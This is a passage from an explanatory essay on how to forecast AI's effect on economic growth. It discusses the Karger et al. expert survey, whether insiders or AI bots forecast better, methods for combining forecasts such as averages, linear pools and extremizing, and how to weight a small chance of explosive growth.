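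The cap on growth has the opposite effect. Karger and colleagues limited growth to 10 percent so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. Suppose nine economists expect 3.3 percent growth in the rapid scenario, a tenth expects 30, and all ten expect 2.4 percent otherwise. Capping the tenth forecast at 10 cuts the gap between the scenarios from 3.6 points to 1.6. This reduces the variance from disagreement about AI by a factor of five, but the variance from disagreement about growth within the rapid scenario by a factor of 16. Without the cap, economics would probably account for even more of the disagreement. The cap also hides how much growth the most extreme respondents expect, so the pooled ranges can't be used to estimate the chance of growth above 10 percent.

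The scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030, so for the late 2040s the method cannot separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics. Two economists may agree about AI in 2030 but expect very different AI in 2040, and the method counts this as disagreement about economics.

Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part in the survey, describes this case. He expects AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s in both the moderate and the rapid scenario, so which scenario occurs hardly affects his forecast for 2050. In a similar LEAP survey, he forecast growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050.

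He also objects that capabilities and adoption are hard to separate over such long periods. If AI can found and run companies, it doesn't have to wait for existing firms to reorganise, so its abilities determine how fast it spreads. This is a good objection to the split for 2045–2049, but it matters much less for 2025–2029. He agrees that his disagreement with the median participant about 2030 is probably about how fast AI will spread.

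Two other comparisons support Karger and colleagues. In LEAP's version of the survey, the median computer scientist gave the scenario of rapid AI progress a 15 percent chance, and the median economist gave it 20 percent. But the computer scientists expected 5.0 percent growth in that scenario in 2025–2029, while the economists expected 3.0 percent.

The other comparison is a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would speed up at least threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. When they assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5 and 18 percent.

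The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences. For each of several extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. The sample was tiny and the events were much more extreme than those a GDP forecast covers, but the pattern is the same.

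Cunningham and Karger et al. can both be right because they compared different people. Cunningham's collection includes estimates for AI that does all human work and for AI that does little more than it could in 2023, so most of the difference between the estimates comes from assumptions about AI. Karger et al.'s respondents all forecast the same three scenarios, and most of their disagreement up to 2030 is about economics.

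An AI system passing another benchmark early is therefore only a weak reason to raise the 2.5 percent forecast. Evidence that firms are adopting AI faster than economists expected, or gaining more from it, would be a much stronger reason.

### How much do insiders know?

People at AI companies see new models before the public does, but the surveys show little sign of an advantage. The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey, about half of them company staff, gave the rapid scenario only a slightly higher probability than the economists did. On the METR question, the experts forecast 3.4 hours and the superforecasters forecast 3.5, which was slightly closer to the actual result. Specialists clearly did better on AI in the 2022 tournament, but that lead may have disappeared as information about AI spread.

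The survey may have missed the AI insiders who expect the largest impact. Bayesian Investor notes that only 30 people completed it, from an initial list of 2,209 AI industry professionals that included duplicates. He suspects that those who saw little impact from AI were the most willing to take a day off work to respond. The bias could also go the other way, as it may have among the economists, and with a response rate of about 1 percent, nobody can tell which way it went.

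Insiders' public statements are far more extreme than the survey answers. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent growth. In the survey's rapid scenario, where AI can outperform people at most tasks, the median AI expert's 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s is 9.3 percent. A typical AI expert in the survey would therefore give Amodei's range less than a 10 percent chance, even in that scenario.

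Insiders' financial interests are one possible reason for this difference. A survey that reports only group results removes most of the reward for exaggerating.

Staff at AI companies can give biased forecasts even when they are honest. People who expect AI to transform the economy are more likely to take a job at an AI company, so its staff would be unusually optimistic even if working there taught them nothing. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

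Inside knowledge is most useful for forecasting what AI will be able to do in the next year or so. An insider's forecast of growth in the 2040s deserves about as much weight as one from any other well-informed person who has thought hard about the question.

### Are AI systems good forecasters?

AI systems now forecast short-run events about as well as professionals. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares the two on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier.

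Metaculus usually multiplies the logarithmic score by 100, so a 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 percent more probability than the bots did. A 0.26-point lead means 0.3 percent more, which makes no practical difference.

Forecasters seem to have underestimated this kind of AI progress too, although they were asked about a different test. In early 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat a superforecaster benchmark on ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on a changing set of questions. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

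Some superforecasters thought beating the benchmark would prove little, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The human scores date from 2024 and cover different questions from the AI scores, so comparing the two requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial prices, where access to data matters more than judgement. The benchmark also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one could eventually pass by luck.

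Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in these objections, but they are reasonable. The first objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, because the bots and the professionals answered the same questions.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines are backward-looking when data are sparse and conditions are changing, which would be a serious weakness in forecasting a structural break. But people are not clearly better at this. The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress and couldn't beat a rule that just extended the trend.

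A tie between bots and professionals on questions that resolve within months is very little evidence of how well either can forecast growth in 2045. Bots also learn from the same economic research and news that human experts read. A bot that forecasts 2.5 percent growth may be repeating the published consensus, so its answer shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

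## How should many forecasts be combined into one?

For a single best guess, a simple average or median of many forecasts is hard to beat, and elaborate weighting schemes often do worse. Combining ranges is harder, because two standard methods can turn the same answers into very different forecasts. For the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed, the top of the 80 percent interval for growth in 2025–2029 is 4.0 percent under one method and 4.56 percent under the other. The choice of method would matter much more for a panel of confident forecasters who disagreed widely.

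### What an average can and can't remove

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea to Francis Galton, who in 1906 went to a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was remarkably close. An exact identity explains why averages do well:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

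If three forecasters predict growth of 1.5, 2.0 and 4.0 percent and actual growth is 2.7 percent, their average forecast of 2.5 percent misses by 0.2 points. The average is closer than any of the three forecasts because their errors fell on both sides of the outcome and mostly cancelled. The forecasters' squared errors average 1.21, and subtracting the variance of their forecasts, 1.17, leaves 0.04, which is the squared error of the average forecast.

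The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts. Variance can't be negative, so the average forecast never does worse than the individuals do on average. It can still do worse than most of them. If nine people forecast 2 percent growth, one forecasts 12 and growth is 2, the average of 3 is less accurate than nine of the ten forecasts. But the forecaster who is closest on one question is seldom closest on the next, so over many questions an average is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters, as the median was in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

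Averaging forecasts can't remove an error they all share. The five forecasts for 1998 in Krane's comparison were within 0.4 points of each other and all about 2 points too low. Their variance was at most 0.04 and their squared errors averaged around 4, so averaging the forecasts removed at most about 1 percent of the squared error.

If every forecaster has the same typical error σ, errors average zero over time, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then for n forecasters

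squared typical error of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each forecaster has a typical error of 1.2 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error falls to 0.89 points for an average of ten forecasts and 0.85 for an average of 69. Adding more forecasters would not reduce it below about 0.85. The average of the 69 economists in the AI survey would then be about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it could easily be above 0.5 among economists who read the same data and papers.

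### Mean, median or trimmed mean?

The mean averages all the answers, and the median takes the middle one. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. If nine forecasters say 2.5 percent and a tenth says 30, the mean is 5.25, and both the median and the trimmed mean are 2.5.

Wang and colleagues find little agreement about whether the mean or the median is more accurate. One of the studies they review favoured the mean, two favoured the median, and another found no significant difference. Trimming looked most useful when the individual forecasts varied a lot.

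The median protects against careless answers, which matters in an eight-hour survey with hundreds of boxes. But it also discards the view of one forecaster in ten who has noticed something the other nine missed. It is a poor summary of a divided panel. If six people say 10 percent and five say 2, the median is 10. If one of the six switches to 2, the median drops to 2, while the mean only moves from 6.4 to 5.6.

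Karger and colleagues report medians for growth but averages for the probabilities of the three AI scenarios. If each person's probabilities add up to 100 percent, the averages will too, but the medians may not. The economists' median probabilities were 38.3, 50.0 and 10.0 percent, which add up to 98.3 percent.

### Should better forecasters count for more?

In theory, yes. Bates and Granger started the modern literature in 1969 by working out the weights that make the combined error as small as possible. For two unbiased forecasters, *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives the weight on the first as

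w = (σ₂² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors and c is the covariance of the errors (the correlation times σ₁ times σ₂). If the errors are independent, c is zero and this becomes the formula for weights in the first section.

Suppose two forecasters typically miss by 1.0 and 1.2 points, roughly the five-year records of Blue Chip and the White House, and assume their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best combination puts 92 percent of the weight on the more accurate forecaster. It typically misses by 1.00 points, compared with 1.04 for equal weights, so knowing the best weights exactly reduces the typical error by less than 0.05 points.

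An analyst has to estimate the correlation between the two forecasters' errors from their record. With nine separate five-year periods and an estimate of 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. The formula puts 63 percent of the weight on the better forecaster at 0.3, and 212 percent on the better forecaster and minus 112 percent on the other at 0.96. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the analyst uses the weights for 0.96, the combined forecast typically misses by 1.32 points, which is worse than either forecaster alone.

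Stock and Watson named this problem the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, after finding that simple averages kept beating weights that should have been better. Smith and Wallis (2009) explained it much as in the example. When the best weights are close to equal, the noise in estimating them adds more error than the weights remove. Changes in the economy add to the problem, since weights that suited one period may not suit the next. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), estimated "optimal" weights may do worse than a simple average when all the models are somewhat wrong and a structural break occurs, conditions that forecasters of AI's effects have to prepare for.

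Bates and Granger also suggested a cruder method that ignores the correlations and weights each forecaster by the inverse of her average squared error. In the example, the better forecaster gets 59 percent and the other 41. These weights are nearly equal, so the method carries little risk but gives a forecast close to the simple average. Later tests on more forecasts and longer horizons confirmed that ignoring correlations works better than estimating them.

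Even ranking two forecasters takes a long record. If their typical errors are 1.0 and 1.2 and those errors have a correlation of 0.8, it would take about 50 separate periods for the difference to reach two standard errors, or about 250 years for five-year growth forecasts.

Past accuracy is more useful for deciding whom to include. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites work by Winkler and Clemen in which averaging only the strong performers reduced the error. According to Wang and colleagues, Lichtendahl and Winkler drop forecasting models that do worse than a simple benchmark, exclude pairs whose errors are too alike, and weight the remaining models equally.

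Superforecasters are chosen in a similar way, but no economist has a track record that would justify giving their forecast of growth in the 2040s more weight than another's.

### Two ways to combine ranges

Two forecasters each give a bell curve for annual growth with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The first centres hers on 2 percent and the second on 6 percent.

Two forecasters might each predict growth with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, one centred on 2 percent and the other on 6 percent. Quantile averaging averages their percentiles. Their 10th percentiles are 0.7 and 4.7 percent, so the combined 10th percentile is 2.7 percent. Doing the same for every percentile gives a bell curve centred on 4 percent, also with a standard deviation of 1 point. A linear pool averages their probabilities instead. The first forecaster gives an 84 percent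 chance that growth will be below 3 percent and the second gives 0.1 percent, so the combined chance is 42 percent. Repeating this for every growth rate gives a curve with two peaks, at 2 and 6 percent.

The pool's standard deviation follows from a general rule:

variance of the pool = average of the forecasters' variances + variance of their central forecasts

Here that is 1 + 4 = 5, and the square root of 5 is about 2.2.

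| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 80 percent interval | 0.7 to 3.3 | 4.7 to 7.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| Chance of growth between 3 and 5 percent | 16% | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Chance of growth above 6 percent | under 0.01% | 50% | 2% | 25% |

The quantile average gives a 68 percent chance to a range that both forecasters think unlikely. A pension fund that used it would plan for 4 percent growth, which neither forecaster expects.

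Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, studied whether to combine epidemic forecasts with a linear pool or by quantile averaging. They recommend a linear pool if the forecasters describe different possible futures, because their disagreement is then part of the uncertainty. If instead every forecaster is giving a noisy version of the same distribution, the disagreement is an error to average away, and they recommend quantile averaging. When past data can't show which method works better, they advise choosing according to why the forecasters differ. Past data usually can't show this for forecasts of AI's effect on growth, because those forecasts are about the distant future or about scenarios that may never happen.

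The linear pool is right when the forecasters are describing different futures, as when the first thinks AI will stay an office tool and the second thinks it will automate research. Quantile averaging is right when both use the same model and one of them has slightly older data.

At least one of the forecasters is probably overconfident. If both were calibrated and their errors were independent, their central forecasts would be at least 4 points apart only about once in 200 times. A combined standard deviation of 1 therefore can't be trusted. If the forecasts were centred on 2.3 and 2.7 instead, the pool's standard deviation would be 1.02, and the choice of method would hardly matter.

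*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that experts disagree about which of the two methods to use, and proposes a compromise between them. The compromise helps when there are enough past outcomes to test how much weight each method should get, but for long-run growth there aren't.

### The AI survey, combined both ways

Karger and colleagues combine respondents' growth forecasts in two ways. For their main results, they take the median of all respondents' 10th percentiles, then do the same for the 50th and 90th. This resembles quantile averaging but uses medians instead of means. To show disagreement, they also fit a bell curve to each respondent's three percentiles and combine the curves in a linear pool.

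| Economists' 80 percent interval for annual growth, 2025–2029 | Median percentiles | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 1.0 to 4.0 | 0.73 to 4.56 |
| Rapid AI scenario | 1.2 to 5.5 | 1.21 to 6.42 |

The pooled interval is 28 percent wider in the unconditional forecast and 21 percent wider in the rapid scenario, where all the extra width is at the upper end. For 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, the 90th percentile rises from 7.0 to 8.43 percent.

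Disagreement between respondents explains less than half of the extra width that a linear pool gives the unconditional forecast. The pool has a standard deviation of 1.49 points, compared with about 1.2 implied by the median percentiles. Differences between people account for about 16 percent of the pooled variance, as calculated in the previous section, and removing them leaves a standard deviation of about 1.37. Most of the increase therefore comes from a minority of respondents who gave very wide ranges, because the pool counts the full width of those ranges and the median ignores it.

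In the example with forecasts of 2 and 6 percent, disagreement accounted for 80 percent of the variance. It accounts for a much smaller share among the economists because each of them is so unsure, so the pooled interval is not evidence that they are split into opposing camps.

Karger and colleagues prefer the median percentiles for accuracy. They reason that each person's percentiles are noisy estimates of underlying ones, and that the pooled distribution shows the full variety of views but isn't built to be calibrated. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* gives some support to the first point. It finds that medians are better calibrated than averaged probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated, but the economists are clearly not independent.

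For 2025–2029, the median percentiles seem better, since they already match the size of past five-year errors. The pool suits the late 2040s better, because respondents disagree about what kind of economy AI will have produced by then. For example, the AI experts' median of 5.3 percent in the rapid scenario does not show the wide split among them.

### Why does a pool of good forecasters come out too wide?

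A linear pool, which is a weighted average of forecasters' probabilities, is underconfident when the forecasters are each calibrated but disagree at least some of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan proved this in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). A year earlier, they had shown that the pool is uncalibrated for yes-or-no events.

When a forecaster is calibrated, the outcome is equally likely to fall at any percentile of her distribution. The outcome's percentile in the pool is the average of its percentiles in the individual forecasts. An average of two such percentiles tends to fall near the middle, for the same reason that two dice add up to seven more often than to two or twelve. Outcomes therefore fall in the middle of the pooled range too often, so the range is too wide.

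An invented example shows how much too wide a pooled forecast can be. In it, growth next year is 2.5 percent plus the effects of investment and AI adoption, which are independent random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. One forecaster knows the investment effect exactly and the other knows the adoption effect, and each gives a calibrated bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging the two curves gives an 80 percent interval that will contain the outcome 96 percent of the time.

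Quantile averaging doesn't fix this. In the same example, its 80 percent interval would contain the outcome 93 percent of the time. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) finds a similar result in a case with three forecasters. The average forecast has an expected squared error of 2.83, but the expected variance is 3.5 with quantile averaging and 4.16 with a linear pool.

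Ranjan and Gneiting's correction is to pass the pooled probabilities through a curve that pushes them away from the middle. In the beta-transformed linear pool, the curve comes from a standard family with two adjustable numbers, α and β. If both are 2, the chance p that growth will be below some level becomes

3p² − 2p³

The correction changes a 10 percent chance to 2.8 percent and a 90 percent chance to 97.2 percent, and leaves 50 percent unchanged. The range that held 80 percent of the probability now holds 94 percent, which is about right for the two forecasters who each had half the information. A simpler correction, the spread-adjusted pool, narrows or widens each person's distribution by a fixed factor before pooling.

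Analysts have to fit these numbers to past forecasts and outcomes. They can't do this for growth twenty years ahead, because no such record exists. Even where records exist, the gain may be small. Wang and colleagues cite case studies in which the corrected pools did no better than the simple one.

Most forecasters aren't calibrated. The Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes its panel's probabilities as an equally weighted linear pool. Its panelists are overconfident more than a year ahead, so the pool's extra width partly corrects their error. But pooling doesn't correct overconfidence if all the forecasters are overconfident about the same outcomes, because then they don't disagree enough to widen the pool.

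Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, tested both methods on the SPF's forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles beat averaging probabilities whether the pool was overconfident or underconfident. This is the best direct evidence for macroeconomic forecasts, but it comes from ordinary short-term forecasts, where panelists have a similar picture of the economy and mostly differ by a few tenths of a point. It is weak evidence for how to combine forecasts from a panel that splits over whether growth will reach 10 percent.

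### When should the average move further out?

In the example with two half-informed forecasters, suppose both effects turn out to be +1 percentage point. Each forecaster predicts 3.5 percent growth, so the average forecast is also 3.5 percent, but actual growth is 4.5 percent. Each raised her forecast by one point for a different reason, so the two increases should be added together.

When forecasters have different evidence, their combined probability can be higher than any of their individual ones. Two people start from even odds that productivity growth will top 2 percent next year. One sees good investment data and goes to 70 percent. The other hasn't seen the data but hears from several firms that AI is saving them time, and also goes to 70. Each piece of evidence raises the odds from 1 to 7/3. If the two are independent, their effects multiply, so together they justify odds of 49/9,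 or a probability of 84 percent. Five such people with independent evidence would justify nearly 99 percent.

Forecasting researchers call this adjustment extremizing, because it moves an averaged probability away from 50 percent and towards 0 or 100. A common form is

adjusted log odds = a × average log odds

where a is 1 for no adjustment and more than 1 for a push outward. In the example with two people, a is 2.

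Extremizing fails when the forecasters share information. If two people reached 70 percent after reading the same report, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and their combined forecast should stay at 70 percent. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the adjustment should be large for forecasts from widely different sources and small for those from close collaborators. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs very little extremizing or none, since the members know a lot and have already pooled their knowledge.

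The respondents to the AI survey saw the same background material and chart of past growth, so they are more like the collaborators. Extremizing their answers would mostly count the chart many times.

Pushing an average away from 50 percent can also move it in the wrong direction when the event is rare. The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 percent, which this adjustment lowers to 2.6 percent with a = 2. But if two people each started at 5 percent and rose to 14 percent after seeing independent evidence for rapid progress, their combined forecast should be about 33 percent. The adjustment should therefore move the average away from the starting point. For the arrival of AI that outdoes people at most tasks, nobody knows what the starting point should be, so even the direction of the adjustment is unclear.

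### Asking forecasters about each other

One way to find out how much information forecasters share is to ask each for her own answer and a prediction of the others' average answer. For questions with a few possible answers, Dražen Prelec of MIT and two colleagues proposed a rule of this kind in 2017, which chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. People with rare knowledge tend to expect that others lack it, so an answer that is more popular than predicted probably reflects good private information.

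For a number such as growth, the same idea moves the average forecast away from the average that forecasters predicted the group would give. In an invented example, true growth is 3.2 percent, but everyone has seen a chart suggesting 2.0 percent. Each person also has private evidence that is noisy but correct on average. If each person gives the chart and her own evidence equal weight, the forecasts average 2.6 percent. The chart pulls the average down, and a larger panel doesn't correct this.

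Each person knows that the others saw the chart but not what private evidence they have, so her best prediction of their answers is closer to the chart than her own answer is. These predictions average 2.3. The forecasts themselves average 2.6, and the 0.3 difference is a sign that the private evidence points higher than the chart does. Adding 0.3 to the average forecast gives 2.9, which halves the error.

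In this example the right adjustment is twice the gap, but the right size depends on how good the private evidence is, which a real analyst wouldn't know. The method also relies on people predicting each other's answers sensibly, and it can't correct a mistake that also appears in everyone's private evidence. Still, it requires only one extra question, and it is best suited to correcting for anchoring on a chart.

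### What if whole groups disagree?

Putting everyone into one pool weights each group by its size. In a pool of everyone who answered the AI survey, the general public would have 72 percent of the weight.

The median expert forecast depends on which experts are recruited. In the rapid scenario, it was 4.0 percent growth for 2045–2049 in the main survey and 5.0 percent in the separate LEAP panel. Economists made up 57 percent of the experts in the main survey and 23 percent in LEAP. This difference explains part of the gap, but economists and AI experts also each gave higher forecasts in LEAP.

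A better procedure is to combine the answers within each group first and then decide how much weight each group deserves. A second group is valuable mainly because its errors differ from the first group's. If the economists' average typically misses by 0.85 points, adding a thousand more economists leaves the typical error at 0.85. Averaging their forecast with that of an equally accurate group whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with theirs reduces the typical error to 0.76.

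Before choosing the weights, it helps to combine one group's scenario probabilities with another's growth forecasts to see what the groups disagree about. The AI experts' median growth forecasts for 2045–2049 were 2.6, 4.0 and 5.3 percent in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, compared with the economists' 2.0, 2.8 and 3.5 percent.

| Implied growth, 2045–2049 | Economists' growth forecasts | AI experts' growth forecasts |
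|---|---|---|
| Economists' scenario probabilities | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| AI experts' scenario probabilities | 2.6% | 3.7% |

(The second row uses the AI experts' 16.1 percent for the rapid scenario and divides the rest as the economists did. Combining medians this way is approximate, and the AI experts' own unconditional median was lower, at 3.0 percent.)

Switching from the economists' growth forecasts to the AI experts' changes the combined forecast by a full percentage point, while switching probabilities changes it almost not at all. The AI experts' inside knowledge of AI up to 2030 is therefore not a reason to move towards their growth forecast. A reader would have reason to move if she believed they understood better how very capable AI changes an economy, or had a better idea of what AI will be like after 2030. Economists have the stronger claim to understanding the economic effects, and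 AI experts may have the stronger claim to foreseeing AI after 2030. Giving the economists twice the weight produces a growth forecast of about 3 percent.

The test that Howerton and colleagues suggest points to different methods for combining ranges within groups and between groups. People within a group mostly share a picture of the economy and differ in the details, so median percentiles are a reasonable summary. Groups with different pictures should be combined in a linear pool, which averages their probabilities. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gives a 10 percent chance that growth in 2045–2049 will exceed 7 percent. The AI experts' percentiles imply about 29 percent, if their range follows a bell curve. An equally weighted pool gives 20 percent.

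Quantile averaging gives 19 percent, so the choice of method changes the result by only one percentage point here. Both groups' ranges are so wide that they mostly overlap. The weights given to each group matter more, because a reader who trusts only the economists would put the chance at half the pooled figure.

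## How much weight should the forecast get in a given decision?

The economists' forecast deserves nearly all the weight in work that depends on ordinary growth up to 2030, such as a budget projection. It deserves much less in disaster planning, which depends on small chances of growth or job loss far outside the usual range. The same forecast can serve both purposes if the user checks it, corrects its range and adds a small chance of much faster growth. US growth over 2025–2029 makes a good worked example because forecasters have a long record of five-year forecasts.

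### Check the numbers, then the range

The first step is to check whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent with each other. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the economists' scenario forecasts, weighted by the scenario probabilities, reproduce their unconditional forecast of 2.5 percent. The same calculation for the AI experts' late-2040s forecasts gives 3.7 percent, but their stated forecast is 3.0 percent. That gap is large enough that anyone relying on the AI experts has to decide which figure to believe.

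The second step is to make the range at least as wide as past errors. The median economist's interval of 1.0 to 4.0 percent matches the typical five-year miss of 1.2 points, so it needs no correction. If a bank economist forecasts 2.5 percent with an interval of 2 to 3, that interval implies a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Her best guess may be fine, but a user should widen her range to 1.0 to 4.0 percent.

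### Add the chance of a break

Three breaks in trend productivity growth in about 75 years is a rate of 4 percent a year, so the chance of at least one in a decade is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. Three events are very few to estimate a rate from, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the chance per decade runs from about 8 to 69 percent. Each break moved the trend by 1 to 1.5 points, up or down.

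Breaks of this size hardly affect a five-year forecast, because a break that comes partway through changes only the remaining years. Even if there were a 50% chance of a 1.25-point break in either direction by 2030, the standard deviation would rise only from 1.2 to 1.3. Past forecast errors also include the effect of past breaks, so adding much more for breaks would count them twice.

Breaks matter more for the late 2040s. With a 4 percent chance of a break each year, the economy would average 0.8 breaks in 20 years. If each break moved the trend by 1.25 points in a random direction, the standard deviation of the trend would be √(0.8 × 1.25²), or about 1.1 points. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus got the same figure for growth to 2100 using a different method.

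Forecasts can miss by this much for reasons unrelated to AI. Fernald (2016) argued from population and productivity trends that US GDP would probably grow 1.5 to 1.75 percent a year over the next seven to ten years. It grew about 2.5 percent a year over the next eight.

Some users will think AI makes an upward break more likely than the historical rate suggests. A 50 percent chance of an upward break of 1.25 points, at a random date in the five years, raises the average forecast by 0.3 points. But the economists' 2.5 percent already seems to include about half a point for AI, so adding the 0.3 makes sense only if the user expects more from AI than the economists do.

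### Add a small chance of much faster growth

No break in the US record looks like the growth that AI optimists describe, so that possibility needs its own weight. The first thing to do is convert the headline 15 percent from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which is the rate in the final year only, into a five-year average. Their GDP index rises from 100 at the start of 2024 to 149.3 at the start of 2030. Without AI's help it would have been about 102 at the start of 2025, so average growth over 2025–2029 is

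(149.3 / 102)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.079

or about 8 percent a year. Nearly two of those five years have already passed at ordinary rates, and getting there would now take about 10 percent a year from mid-2026.

The table mixes a bell curve for the economists' forecast (mean 2.5 percent, standard deviation 1.2 points) with one for a fast-growth view (mean 8 percent, standard deviation 2 points).

| Weight on the fast view | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of growth above 6% |
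|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 4.4% |
| 10% | 3.1 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.6% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 17% |

A 10 percent weight raises the mean by more than half a point and the median by less than 0.2 points. Two people can therefore agree that 2.7 percent is the middle of the range and still disagree about whether the chance of growth above 6 percent is negligible or one in twelve.

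Compounding makes the gap between mean and median far larger over longer periods. After 25 years of 2.5 percent growth, GDP is 1.9 times its starting size. A forecaster who gives that path a 95 percent chance and 25 years of 10 percent growth a 5 percent chance gets a mean of 2.3 times. Raising the fast case to 20 percent growth raises the mean to 6.5 times. Neither mean describes a likely outcome. A mean forecast of GDP in 2050 is close to useless unless the forecaster also states the probability and growth rate assumed for the fast case.

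### Where can that weight come from?

Economic models show what would have to be true for growth to take off, but not how likely that is. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, conclude that weak links tame the growth explosion, but how long the weak links will last is a matter of judgment. Even the economists and forecasters who take explosive growth most seriously rely on judgment for their probabilities. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent if AI can broadly replace human labour.

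Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, estimated the probability of explosive growth in two parts, which makes the estimate easier to check. He defined explosive growth as world output growing more than 30 percent a year. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed him, he gave a probability of more than 30 percent that human-level AI would arrive early enough this century for explosive growth to occur by 2100, and more than one-third that explosive growth would follow if it did. Together these come to at least 10 percent. He also gave a probability of at least 25 percent that the world economy would take about 50 years to double, growing only 1.4 percent a year.

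His first number now looks low, since AI has improved much faster than most people expected in 2021. Raising it to 90 percent and keeping the second at one-third gives 30 percent by 2100. A forecast for 2030 should use only part of that probability, because it covers the whole century. Spread evenly, 10 percent by 2100 is about 0.6 percent for each five-year period, and 30 percent is about 2 percent. A user who expects human-level AI soon should put much more of the total in the next two decades, though there is still little time before 2030 to build the power plants and factories.

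Long-run history offers a different route. Output growth was close to zero for most of the past 10,000 years and then sped up enormously. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted an equation to this record that, without its random shocks, is

growth rate = s × outputᴮ

If B is 0, the growth rate stays constant. If B is 1, it doubles every time output doubles. For any B above 0, output becomes infinite after 1 / (B × the current growth rate) years, which is 67 years if B is 0.5 and growth is 3 percent. Roodman's fitted model, which includes the shocks, puts the median date for infinite output at 2047. He doesn't think output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

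Ben Garfinkel objected in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the evidence for this smooth acceleration is weak, partly because estimates of premodern output are so poor. Growth must have sped up at some point, though. If income per person had always grown 2 percent a year, people in 1500 would have been about 1,500 times poorer than people in 1870, and nobody could have survived. But growth would also have been much slower in the past if it jumped once, in the Industrial Revolution, and has no tendency to jump again. Roodman replied that the hypothesis shouldn't require growth to rise in exact proportion to output, since a B below 1 also gives acceleration.

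The bigger problem is that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for the last 150 years. Davidson addresses this in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they got richer. If AI systems can do research, extra output could again buy more researchers and restart the loop.

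This explains both the acceleration and the century and a half of steady growth well, but it makes everything depend on AI replacing researchers, which is the point in dispute. History is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It gives a reason not to treat 2 percent growth as fixed, but it is a poor guide to when growth might speed up. According to Davidson, Roodman's model gives a 50 percent chance that world growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2043. Someone who thinks the model has a 20 percent chance of being right, and that such growth has no chance otherwise, would put the probability at 10 percent.

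Leaving out the fast view, as a sceptic who thinks all these numbers are made up might prefer, still amounts to giving it a probability, and an extremely low one. A bell curve centred on 2.5 percent with a standard deviation of 1.2 points gives growth above 8 percent a probability of about one in 400,000. Nobody's forecasting record could justify that much confidence, especially with only about nine separate five-year periods to learn from.

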